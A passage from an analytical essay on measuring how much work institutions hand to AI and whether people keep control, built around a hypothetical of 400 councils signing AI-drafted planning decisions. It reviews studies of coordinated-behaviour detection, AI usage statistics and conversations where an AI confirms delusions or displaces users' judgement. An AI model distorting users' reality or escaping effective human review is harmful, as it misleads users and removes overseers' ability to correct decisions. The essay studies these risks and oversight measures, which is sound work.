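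√(2 × ln(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1)) and √2 × n ÷ k²

Below that level, the false positive rate and the share of missed groups add up to at least 34% for any test. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 20 needs an average score of about 0.81, while a group of 400 needs about 0.09. A slight resemblance can therefore be detectable when hundreds of accounts share it.

But a tightly linked group may not be an operation. Under the model that allowed for each account's usual hours, the operation was in theory impossible to detect reliably in 51 networks. A significance test still found an unusually dense group in 47 of them, but the group typically contained almost none of the operation's accounts. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all seven kinds of action, the groups they found consisted mostly of ordinary accounts and were more tightly synchronised than the real operations.

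Previous studies had suggested that different countries' influence operations were coordinating with one another. Pantè and others (2025) added ordinary accounts to the comparison and found no statistical evidence of such coordination.

### Legitimate groups that look coordinated

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared ten state-linked Twitter campaigns with the US Congress, the UK Parliament, a community of academic security researchers and some random accounts. The legislators and researchers are a harder comparison than the random accounts, which have little reason to act together. Vargas, Emami and Traynor built networks for each group from six kinds of behaviour, such as posting the same link within a minute, and trained a classifier on the size and shape of those networks.

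The classifier did very well on new activity from campaigns it had already seen, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. On campaigns and communities it had not seen, F1 fell to 0.71. It still caught 88% of the campaigns' activity, but its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was only 60%. That test used three legitimate groups for every campaign. With nine, precision fell to 28%, and a real platform has far more legitimate groups per campaign than that.

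Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a legitimate group for a campaign. Three of them followed public events: the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that February, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. After the State of the Union, for example, members of Congress were all tweeting about the speech they had just watched. The researchers found no event to explain the other seven days.

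Coordination can also be a matter of degree, as Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*. They linked the 10,782 most prolific retweeters of the campaign by the tweets they had in common. They then removed the weakest links a few at a time, rather than choosing one cut-off, and tracked which groups held together. A group with a score of 0.9 still holds together when only the strongest 10% of links remain.

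Small groups of activists were among the most strongly coordinated. Campaigners against the loan charge, a tax aimed at a form of tax avoidance, scored about 0.9, and women born in the 1950s who objected to changes in the state pension age scored about 0.8. A group that mainly attacked Labour over antisemitism scored about 0.55. The large Labour and Conservative communities each had a tightly coordinated core surrounded by many loosely connected supporters. Coordination was almost unrelated to how automated the accounts seemed.

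A score like this is more informative than a yes or no, but a higher score does not mean a group is more harmful. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identifies 11 coordinated groups in posts about the war and finds that most were engaged in advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian work. The paper recommends that platforms suspend accounts or reduce their visibility only where there is evidence of harm besides the coordination itself.

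Some researchers have tried to gather evidence of harm automatically. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti (2021) measured how much propaganda coordinated groups used in the British election, which provided evidence of harm that the links between accounts did not. But *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that earlier work had only limited success in separating harmful coordination from harmless, or authentic from inauthentic.

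All of these methods can reject the idea that accounts acted independently. They would easily reject it for the 400 hypothetical councils if the null model left out the councils' shared template, rules and deadlines, but they might find nothing unusual if it included all of these. In both cases, the result would not depend on whether officials read the drafts.

### Starting from the outcome

In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) reverse the usual order by looking first for a distorted outcome, such as skewed product ratings, and only then for the accounts involved.

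Their first signal, aggregate distortion, compares a batch of ratings with the product's past ratings. At this stage the software sees only how many ratings of each kind the batch contains, and not who left them. It calculates how many stars, on average, each rating would have to move to make the two sets match. It then subtracts the difference that chance would produce in a batch of that size:

evidence = distance from past ratings − distance expected by chance

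For example, 40% of a product's past ratings might be five stars and the rest four stars. If 60% of the latest 30 ratings are five stars, the distance is 0.20. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.07, and subtracting that leaves evidence of 0.13.

The second signal, account reuse, shows whether the same accounts keep appearing in distorted batches. An account's score is the total evidence from every batch it contributed to. An account that left one rating in each of eight batches like this one would score 1.04. A busy but honest reviewer would contribute to some batches with positive evidence and some with negative, which tend to cancel out.

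Guo and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. Suppose the campaign's accounts are no more active than ordinary ones but gain at least Δ more evidence per period on average, whatever has happened before. If random variation around that average never exceeds c, then the chance that a campaign account fails to outscore an ordinary one after T periods is at most:

exp(−T × Δ² ÷ 2c²)

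With Δ = 0.1 and c = 1, it takes about 600 periods to bring this below 5%. The guarantee does not help with accounts that an operator uses once and abandons, as the ScopeCreep developer did. It also does not cover a campaign whose ratings resemble the product's past ones.

The researchers tested the method by planting five-star ratings in real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They gave each planted account a twin with the same products, dates and number of reviews, but with the original ratings. Counting reviews could not separate the twins (AUC 0.5), while the method scored 0.744. It scored 0.909 in another test, where the planted ratings made opinions more extreme without changing the average, so tracking only the average would have missed them.

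The results were weaker when the planted accounts were mixed in with about 1.68 million real ones. To find half of them, an investigator would have had to inspect about 5,100 accounts ranked by the new score, but only about 900 ranked by number of reviews. Counting reviews worked better because each planted account had left eight in the sample, and few real customers had left that many.

Past ratings were also an unreliable baseline. Ordinary change over time apparently moved the measure more than the manipulation did. Average evidence was 0.104 in later batches with no planted ratings, whereas planted ratings added 0.076 in the main test. In a further test with only three planted ratings per batch, those ratings tended to bring a batch closer to the product's past, and the planted accounts looked less suspicious than their twins.

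### A baseline for planning decisions

Aggregate distortion could be defined for the councils, for example by treating one council's decisions in a month as a batch and sorting them into refusals, approvals and approvals with conditions. The second signal would add little, because anyone with a list of the councils already knows which accounts to ask about. It might also fail. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, the AUC fell to 0.507 when the campaign was active all the time, because ordinary accounts then encountered as much distortion as the campaign's own. The distortion was still visible in the totals. Similarly, a practice that most councils follow every day might change the national figures without making any one council stand out.

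However, a change in decisions is different from a loss of control over them. An assistant that had learned from past decisions might approve the same 85% of applications that officials used to approve, so the measured distortion would be zero even if nobody could overrule the assistant anymore. Conversely, officials who read every draft might approve more applications than before because they agreed with the assistant's reasoning.

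Measuring how often officials change a recommendation would be more useful. Suppose senior officers used to alter 15% of the recommendations their junior colleagues wrote, and now alter 1% of the assistant's. That is a large drop from a baseline related to control. It could still have an innocent explanation, since the assistant may make fewer mistakes than a junior officer.

To measure how much the assistant has changed officials' decisions, researchers would need to know what officials would have decided on the same applications without it. A council's past decisions are the easiest substitute, but a new housing policy or a rise in interest rates could also change the figures. The 100 councils that don't use the assistant face the same policies and interest rates, but they may differ in ways that affect decisions, such as being smaller or more rural. Their officials may also start copying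 decisions that the assistant wrote elsewhere.

The best baseline would come from giving a random sample of applications to officials who work without the assistant. The two sets of decisions would then differ only by chance and by whether the assistant was involved. This would take staff time, and a council could do it only while it still employed people able to decide applications by themselves.

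## Measuring delegation across a population

Researchers can measure how much work people hand over to AI without looking for rule-breaking. Some count the conversations in which an AI does most of the work, some time how long agents run between instructions, and some estimate how much of a body of text an AI wrote. These methods give shares for a whole population, which the published misuse cases can't. But they mainly measure how much work people hand over, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether people still control the result.

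### Directive and collaborative use

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations automatically, as it does with Clio. It distinguishes augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on a task together, from automation, in which Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition, counts two patterns as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user reacts to the result and asks for changes, such as making an email more casual.

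automation share = (directive conversations + feedback loops) ÷ all conversations

In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic classed 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat website. Collaboration had increased slightly in both by February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The June report gives no new overall split between automation and collaboration.

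Delegation can increase overall even if chat use shifts slightly towards collaboration, because people are also moving from chat to agents. Suppose 90% of use is chat, half of which is automated, and 10% is agent sessions, 80% of which are automated. The automated share of all use is then 53%. If the automated share of chat falls to 45% but agents grow to half of all use, the overall share rises to 62.5%. An agent session also counts as one conversation, even if the agent makes dozens of decisions in it.

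The June report's second measure better reflects who makes the decisions. It rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Calculations and translations score low because they leave little to decide, while building a website scores high. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in chat or Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated more to Claude on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

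Claude Code users also tend to choose more capable models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. This suggests that product design affects how much people delegate, which would make design a common cause. But people who already want to hand over a whole task may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the gap doesn't prove that design has this effect.

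An AI can do more work without the person doing less. In work typical of the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

Neither measure covers what happens after the session, so a translation request counts as automation even if a professional translator later checks every line. Long collaborative conversations count as augmentation, including those where the user defers to the AI on every point.

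### Agents that work for longer

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents in Claude Code and through Anthropic's API. It found that, among the longest runs, the time Claude Code worked alone rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Anthropic also studied its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

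A 39% fall in interventions could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people had stopped looking for them, but the success rate makes the first explanation more likely. Programmers can often tell within minutes whether the agent's code works, even if they haven't read all of it, but there is no such test for a planning decision.

Anthropic later examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At that level of use, people may not have time to review what their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees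 responded by building tools to track the agents and by monitoring the process as a whole.

This is the most direct evidence available that the volume of AI work can outgrow people's capacity to check it. It comes from one company, which builds the agents and uses them far more than most, so it may indicate where other workplaces are heading but not where they are now. It also doesn't show that people have lost control, since a manager can run a team of twenty well without reading every email the team sends.

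### Conversations that could disempower the user

Some delegation is worrying within a single conversation. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai's consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. An example of the last is someone who wants to protect a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it, then submits text that doesn't express their position. Their action doesn't reflect their values, even though they understood the facts and knew what they cared about.

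A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. A small Claude model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger one then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user being in a crisis.

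| What the model rated | What counts as severe | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Distorted action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
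| Vulnerable user | The user is in an acute crisis or faces imminent danger | About 1 in 300 |

Moderate cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health. The share was below 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting something they had done on the AI's advice in 0.018%. In one group of cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that the words weren't their own. These percentages are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never mention it to the AI.

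To test the model's ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, a small sample of 350 ratings. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the screening step removed about 12% of the conversations that the full process would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

That is enough to establish that such conversations happen and that they are more common in some areas of life than in others. It is weaker evidence for the lowest rates. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated as severe one in 150 of the conversations that passed the screening, about 735 of those 1,140 would be errors. A test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues say that the study gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

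The data also cover only one week in December, which may not represent the year. The June Economic Index shows that personal conversations rise from about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

To cover a longer period, the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs up more often than average, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that delegation is harmless.

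### When every conversation scores zero

A study like this rates each conversation separately and then adds up the results:

total = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Here h is 1 for a conversation that the model rates as harmful and 0 for any other. Adding up h works for harms that occur inside conversations. If 76,000 people a day leave a chat with a dangerous false belief, the harm to society is at least roughly the sum of the harms to those people. But if all 800,000 of the councils' planning sessions score 0, the total is 0, whatever has happened to the planning system.

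Suppose each of the 400 hypothetical councils plans to respond to a failure of its AI assistant by borrowing two planning officers from one of the 100 councils that still make their own decisions. Those 100 councils employ four officers each. Any council that tested its plan on its own would find that it worked. But if the assistant failed everywhere on the same day, the 400 councils would need 800 officers, and only 400 exist. Rating individual sessions, however carefully, would not reveal the shortage.

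Sharma and colleagues do not claim to measure this. They studied single transcripts because of privacy restrictions, and they recommend following users across several conversations to see how effects build up. That would help with a person who gradually stops making decisions, but not with the shortage of officers. They note that gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them, could occur with or without the kind of harm they measured.

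Their definition of disempowerment deliberately excludes some loss of skill. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because they still understand their situation and can act on their values. The definition is reasonable for one sailor, but it doesn't account for what is lost when every sailor depends on GPS.

### Estimating how much an AI wrote

The measurements described so far depend on an AI developer's own records. Mixture estimation needs only the finished text, so outsiders can use it on anything published. It estimates what share of a large collection of documents came from AI, without deciding who wrote any particular one.

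It relies on words that AI uses more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of texts by people and 9% of texts by AI, and researchers find it in 3% of a new collection. If α is the share written by AI, then:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

3% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 9%

α = (3 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.25

A quarter of the collection came from AI. If it held 10,000 texts, 2,500 would be by AI, and the word would appear in only 225 of those and in 75 texts by people. Using the word to identify AI texts would miss 91% of them, and a quarter of the texts flagged would be by people. The estimate of AI's overall share is much more accurate. If the word's rates in AI and human texts are known exactly, chance alone would usually leave the estimate between about 21% and 29%. With only 400 texts, the estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, so the method is no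 use for judging one author.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study peer reviews, which researchers write to assess one another's papers. They took reviews known to be written by people, then gave an AI the same papers and instructions to produce a matching set. They calculated how often every non-technical adjective appeared in each set. In the real reviews for one 2024 conference, "commendable" was about ten times as common as before, and "meticulous" was about 35 times as common.

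They combined the evidence from all the adjectives. For each sentence x, they calculated P(x), the probability of its particular combination of adjectives in human writing, and Q(x), the probability in AI writing. They then found the value of α that makes this total as large as possible:

sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

Sentences that are much more likely under one source than the other move the estimate of α up or down, and sentences that are equally likely under both don't affect it.

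The researchers tested the method on collections they had mixed themselves, so they knew the true share of AI text. Its error was 3.4 times smaller than that of existing AI-text detectors on material like its training data, and 4.6 times smaller on less familiar material. In the real reviews, they estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. They found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

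AI use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and among reviewers who were less confident or who didn't reply when authors responded to their criticism. These correlations are more relevant to the question of control than the share of text attributed to AI, because they connect AI use with how attentive a reviewer seems to have been. They don't show whether AI use led to inattention or the reverse, and reviewers who were short of time may have both used AI and skipped the replies for that reason.

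### What a share of text assumes

The calculation's accuracy depends on the two known rates. Researchers usually take the human rate from texts written before the AI existed, which assumes that people's writing habits haven't changed since. But people pick up words from what they read. If the word in the example now appears in 2% of human texts instead of 1%, the same observation implies an AI share of 14%, not 25%.

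The AI rate has to match the models and instructions that people used. If a newer model uses the word in only 5% of its texts, the true share would be 50%. Liang and colleagues found that the method worked moderately well when the instructions changed, but developers replace their models every few months, and someone would have to measure the rate for each new one.

The formula also treats each sentence as a separate draw from one of two sources, human or AI. Real sentences often come from both, because a person drafts something and an AI polishes it, or the reverse. Liang's 2025 thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, uses the same two-source model. To make the calculation manageable, Liang and colleagues also assume that each adjective appears independently of the others.

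Newer work tries to measure the mixing inside a single text. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a program that estimates which words an AI has affected and how strongly:

overall AI editing = share of words affected × average strength of the changes

It achieved an average F1 score of 0.916 when sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. Its overall measure falls when people edit an AI's draft but hardly changes when one person edits another's. In principle, a council could use this to estimate how much officials rewrite AI drafts.

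However, very different documents can have the same total. The total is 0.08 if an AI rewrote 10% of the words at a strength of 0.8, or if it lightly edited 80% of them at a strength of 0.1. In a planning decision, the 10% might include the sentence on whether the applicant can build.

If the 500 hypothetical councils published their decisions, mixture estimation could estimate how much of the text came from AI, even if the councils used several different assistants and no developer shared any data. That would be an improvement on methods that depend on a developer's records. But it would measure how much of the writing was delegated, not how much of the decision-making. If an official inspected the site, decided to refuse and had an assistant write up the reasons, the text would be nearly all AI even though a person made the decision. An assistant's verdict would look like human work if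 a clerk entered it into a form in their own words.

### Signs that officials have lost control

In the planning example, four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish the harmless case, where officials read the drafts and could do without the assistant, from the case where officials sign as a formality.

| Sign | What someone would have to find out | What a developer's usage logs contain |
|---|---|---|
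| Overruling | Whether officials change recommendations that are wrong | Objections that officials make during the session |
| Review time | How long officials spend on each draft | The times of requests, but not reading done elsewhere |
| Ability to resume | Whether enough officials could decide applications unaided | Nothing |
| Shared errors | Whether many councils get the same cases wrong | The recommendations, but not which ones were wrong |

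The rate at which officials overrule the assistant can be a misleading measure of how well they check its work. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 applications in each of two councils and gets 40 wrong in each. In one council, the official changes 40 recommendations, including 36 of the wrong ones. In the other, the official changes 40 at random and corrects about one error. Both overrule the assistant 2% of the time. To tell them apart, an experienced planner would have to decide a sample of the applications again, or the council could add test cases with deliberate mistakes and see whether the officials catch them.

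Claude Code's records come closest to this, because programmers usually correct the agent inside the program, where Anthropic can count the interventions. A supplier of planning software could do the same by recording what officials change before they sign. The developer of the underlying model would not have that record unless the supplier shared it.

Nobody can observe how carefully an official reads, but a council's staffing limits it. Spending 20 minutes on each of 2,000 drafts takes about 667 hours a year. If the council gives one person 200 hours for the job, that person can spend at most six minutes on the average draft. Wilmers and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for Anthropic's staff. It can rule out careful review but can't confirm it, because officials who have enough time may still sign without reading.

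Usage logs give a little evidence of whether officials read the recommendations. If an official uploads a new application ten seconds after each recommendation arrives, they are not reading the recommendations at that point, but they may be collecting 30 of them to read together in the afternoon.

Whether officials could resume the work is the hardest thing to learn from records of AI use, since it depends on what people could do without the AI. In the survey that accompanied the June Economic Index, about 9,700 Claude users answered questions, and Anthropic linked their answers to samples of their sessions. 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn more, so the result does not rule out that delegation erodes skills. The respondents were also regular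 users of Claude, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

A council could get a much better answer by switching the assistant off for a week and measuring how many applications its officials decide, and how well. But the 400 councils that all plan to borrow officers would each pass this test if they ran it in different weeks. They would all have to run it in the same week, or somebody would have to count the qualified officers nationwide.

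Hiring may give an earlier warning. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical recruitment. If councils did the same, current officers would keep their jobs and could still take over from the assistant next year, but when they retired, nobody would have learned the work from them. Interviews at companies that chose to buy Claude are limited evidence about the wider economy, and slower hiring can have other causes. Still, a national count of trainee planners would be easy to collect.

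Shared errors would show up only when someone compared the councils. Suppose every council gets 5% of difficult applications wrong, and a researcher sends the same test applications to all 400. If the councils make their mistakes independently, about 20 of them will get any given application wrong, and the applicant would have succeeded almost anywhere else. If they all follow one assistant, all 400 will get the same 5% of applications wrong, though each council's error rate is still 5%. Liang and colleagues cite a similar result for hiring, where employers that use the same algorithm can end up choosing the same people, although nobody could detect this by examining the decisions one at a time.

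Shared errors can be easier to correct than separate ones. When 400 councils make the same mistake, the supplier may be able to fix it everywhere with one update, whereas 400 separate misunderstandings of the law would take years of staff training to correct. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when the neighbouring councils all make it too.

A developer could look for shared errors before councils made any by running test applications through its own model and having planners check the answers. For decisions already made, the records of a national appeals body would be more useful than usage logs, because they cover every council and show which decisions were wrong. They would miss permits that should have been refused, since applicants have no reason to appeal against those.

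## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

There is a good argument that cross-account detection sets a useful precedent, even though appeals records and counts of trainee planners differ greatly from the payment cards and prompt templates that expose a fraud network. AI developers already have tools that can find a pattern in ordinary acts, as Clio did with the spam network, and aggregate delegation also consists of ordinary acts.

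Investigators can even connect activity that looks unrelated. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several clusters of criminals who stole companies' data and demanded money not to publish it. Each cluster seemed to have its own software and ways of working, but investigators compared their methods and aims and concluded that they belonged to one operation, probably run by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts.

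The 400 hypothetical councils differ from a case like this in six ways. They have no common controller, deceive nobody and break no rule. Their behaviour is common, people dispute whether it is harmful, and a developer could not usefully ban any of it. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, and the experience of Facebook and the competition authorities helps show which. Both have faced groups whose combined behaviour did harm without some of the usual signs of wrongdoing.

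### No common controller

Misuse investigators follow links between accounts until they reach a person or an organisation. Links between the councils' accounts lead at most to a software supplier, which has no view on individual planning applications, such as one for a kitchen extension.

American competition law separates the same two situations. Firms break the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price fixing, if they agree on a price, but not if they watch one another and independently arrive at the same price. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that customers could not get a lawsuit past its first stage by pointing to matching behaviour alone. They also had to allege facts suggesting an agreement, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case.

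A later case shows what those facts might be. Between 2005 and 2008, four American mobile carriers each raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, usually from about 5, while their costs were falling. Customers alleged that the carriers had exchanged price information through a trade association and had suddenly replaced varied pricing structures with a uniform one. These allegations were enough for the lawsuit to proceed, and the customers' lawyers then had three years to look for proof. Their best find was a pair of emails from a T-Mobile employee who disliked the increases and called the latest one "colusive". Posner (2015), writing for a federal appeals court in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, concluded that the man was complaining about his own company's decision to follow its rivals, and the customers lost without a trial.

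Courts therefore treat similarity as a reason to look for an agreement, much as a threat-intelligence team treats a shared prompt template as a reason to look for a controller. In the councils' case, the search would find nothing, because they never agreed on anything.

But the carriers' customers paid 20 cents a message whether or not anyone had conspired. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor whose view Posner rejects, argues that the law should forbid this kind of silent coordination too. Even if he is wrong about the law, delegation, like the carriers' pricing, could harm people without a ringleader.

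A shared tool can also partly coordinate its users, as a controller would. In 2024 the US government sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the country. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords who should have been competing followed recommendations from a common model that drew on their rivals' confidential data. Each landlord had signed its own contract with RealPage, and prices could move together without landlords contacting each other. The government still had to allege agreements, but it could cite those contracts. It also had more ordinary evidence, including meetings at which landlords discussed pricing strategy.

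The councils' supplier might deserve similar attention if its default settings pushed all 400 towards the same answers. But landlords, unlike councils, are legally expected to compete, and two councils that decide alike may just be applying the same national rules correctly. A developer could count the councils and find a supplier worth questioning, but nobody is responsible for the total.

### No deception

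Deception gives investigators both a reason to act and something to look for. Facebook discovered how much it relied on detecting deception after the 2020 US presidential election, when groups formed on its platform under the slogan "Stop the Steal" and spread the false claim that the election had been stolen. The movement helped incite the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An internal task force then examined what the company had missed, and BuzzFeed News published the task force's full report.

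The first group appeared on election night. Facebook disabled it because the comments contained so much hate and incitement, then checked whether anyone was coordinating the groups that replaced it, but the early signs were unclear. Individual posts and comments tended not to break any rule, so staff could remove a group or page only when it had accumulated enough violations. "Early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network," the task force wrote.

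When the task force mapped the network, it found that a small number of organisers had promoted Stop the Steal and many real people had then adopted it as their own. About two thirds of members had been invited, and 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited at least 500 others, and 88 of the 137 also ran other Stop the Steal groups. But a third of members had joined without an invitation, 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people, and most administrators were using authentic accounts.

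BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that Facebook's emphasis on fake accounts and inauthentic behaviour had held it back when the people involved were real. The task force admitted that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

This is good evidence that a network can do harm without deceiving anyone about who is in it, and that a company can miss the harm by looking for deception. It is weaker evidence that a developer could spot harmful delegation, because the Stop the Steal groups had more visible warning signs. They contained considerably more hate and incitement than the average political group, and staff had flagged the first one within hours. The councils' sessions contain only routine planning material, such as drawings, local plans and references to frosted glass.

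In one respect, the councils' honesty makes the developer's job easier, or even unnecessary. Fraudsters lie about what they are doing, so someone has to work it out from their account activity. If a ministry asked the councils whether they used an assistant for planning decisions, most would presumably tell the truth.

Officials might be less truthful about whether anyone reads the drafts. An official who signs 40 decisions an hour has good reason not to mention it, and residents may take the signature as assurance that a person considered their case. This would deceive the residents rather than the developer, which would have no record of it.

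### No broken rule

In September 2021, Facebook announced a policy on what it called coordinated social harm. *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) defined this as networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break the company's rules systematically. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, argued that such a network, taken together, could do far more harm than any one post or account. Facebook could now act against the network's core by closing accounts or showing their posts to fewer people.

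The company first used the policy against people associated with Querdenken, a German movement that opposed COVID-19 restrictions and had links to violence against journalists, police and doctors. Facebook removed roughly 150 accounts, pages and groups and blocked the network's web domains, but left other Querdenken content up. Gleicher announced the removals as they happened, so his announcement can't show whether they reduced violence or only moved the network elsewhere.

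Cliff Lampe, a professor of information, welcomed the change in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network* (2021), comparing Facebook's earlier efforts to stamping on cockroaches one at a time. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removals had no legal basis beyond the company's own standards, though it did not doubt that the accounts had spread misinformation.

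The policy is a much narrower precedent than it appears. The task force had asked what Facebook should do about an authentic movement that breaks only the spirit of its rules. Gleicher's answer covers people who work together to break the actual rules repeatedly, and Facebook had already acted against many of the Querdenken network's posts. The company no longer required deception, but it still required rule-breaking. The councils have neither deceived anyone nor broken any rules.

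A new rule for them would be hard to write, for a reason Posner gives in the text-messaging case. If the law banned silent coordination, a firm in a market with few sellers would still have to set a price, but it might not know which price was legal. A council would have a similar problem under a rule against contributing to excessive delegation. The first council to adopt the assistant and the four-hundredth do the same thing, so neither can comply by behaving better. The government could allow only the first 100 councils to use it, but then the rest would be forbidden to do what their neighbours do, just because they were slower to buy the software.

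British competition law offers a way round this. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate an entire market when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of it harms competition. Nobody needs to have done anything illegal (Paul, Weiss, *UK CMA Updates and Consolidates Guidance on Its Wide-Reaching Markets Regime*). According to guidance the CMA (2026) published in February, a feature can be the structure of the market or the conduct of sellers or customers. The CMA can demand information from companies and, after a full investigation, order changes.

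The CMA's investigation of funerals is similar in form to the planning case. The CMA examined whether structure or behaviour might distort competition between funeral directors across many or all local markets, and did not study individual markets in detail. The European Commission (2021) has described a similar proposed tool, which would let it tackle structural harm to competition without finding that a company had broken the law.

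So a public authority can look for harm in a pattern of lawful acts and act on it. But Parliament gave the CMA that power, along with procedures, deadlines and a duty to consult, while an AI developer has only its terms of service. The complaint that Facebook was acting without a legal basis would be stronger against a company that penalised councils for obeying the law.

### A common pattern

Fraud detectors flag unusual behavior, and monitors that compare accounts are generally built to treat what most people do as normal. If 80% of councils use an assistant for planning, such a detector is more likely to flag the 20% that don't.

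This is a serious obstacle to reusing the software, but it makes the underlying question easier to answer. Suppose researchers choose 50 of the country's 500 councils at random and ask each whether the assistant decides its planning applications. If 40 say yes, the estimate is 80%, and the true share will usually be within about 11 percentage points of that. But if a fraud ring controlled one account in 10,000, checking 50 random accounts would give researchers only a 0.5% chance of finding any of the ring's accounts.

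Mistakes also do less harm. Someone wrongly flagged by a fraud detector may lose an account, whereas one wrong answer among 50 councils moves the estimate by two percentage points and harms nobody.

However, a count is useful as a warning only if the developer knows what level is too high. The detector that flagged Anthropic's spammers needed no agreed limit, because even one spam network is too many. But a developer can't tell from the 80% figure alone that it is too high. To foresee a shortage of planning officers, for example, the developer would also have to know how many officers there are.

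### Slow and disputed harm

When a credit card is stolen, the cardholder, the bank and the police all agree that something bad has happened, but people who have thought carefully about aggregate delegation disagree about whether it is bad. Some expect an aligned AI to serve people better than they serve themselves. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, with people losing influence as it continues.

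Events may also never settle the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks by their causes, describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. By then it would be late to start collecting data. Facebook had about nine weeks between the election and the attack on the Capitol, with staff watching closely, and the task force still wrote that it had been very difficult at the time to tell coordination from protected speech by frightened people.

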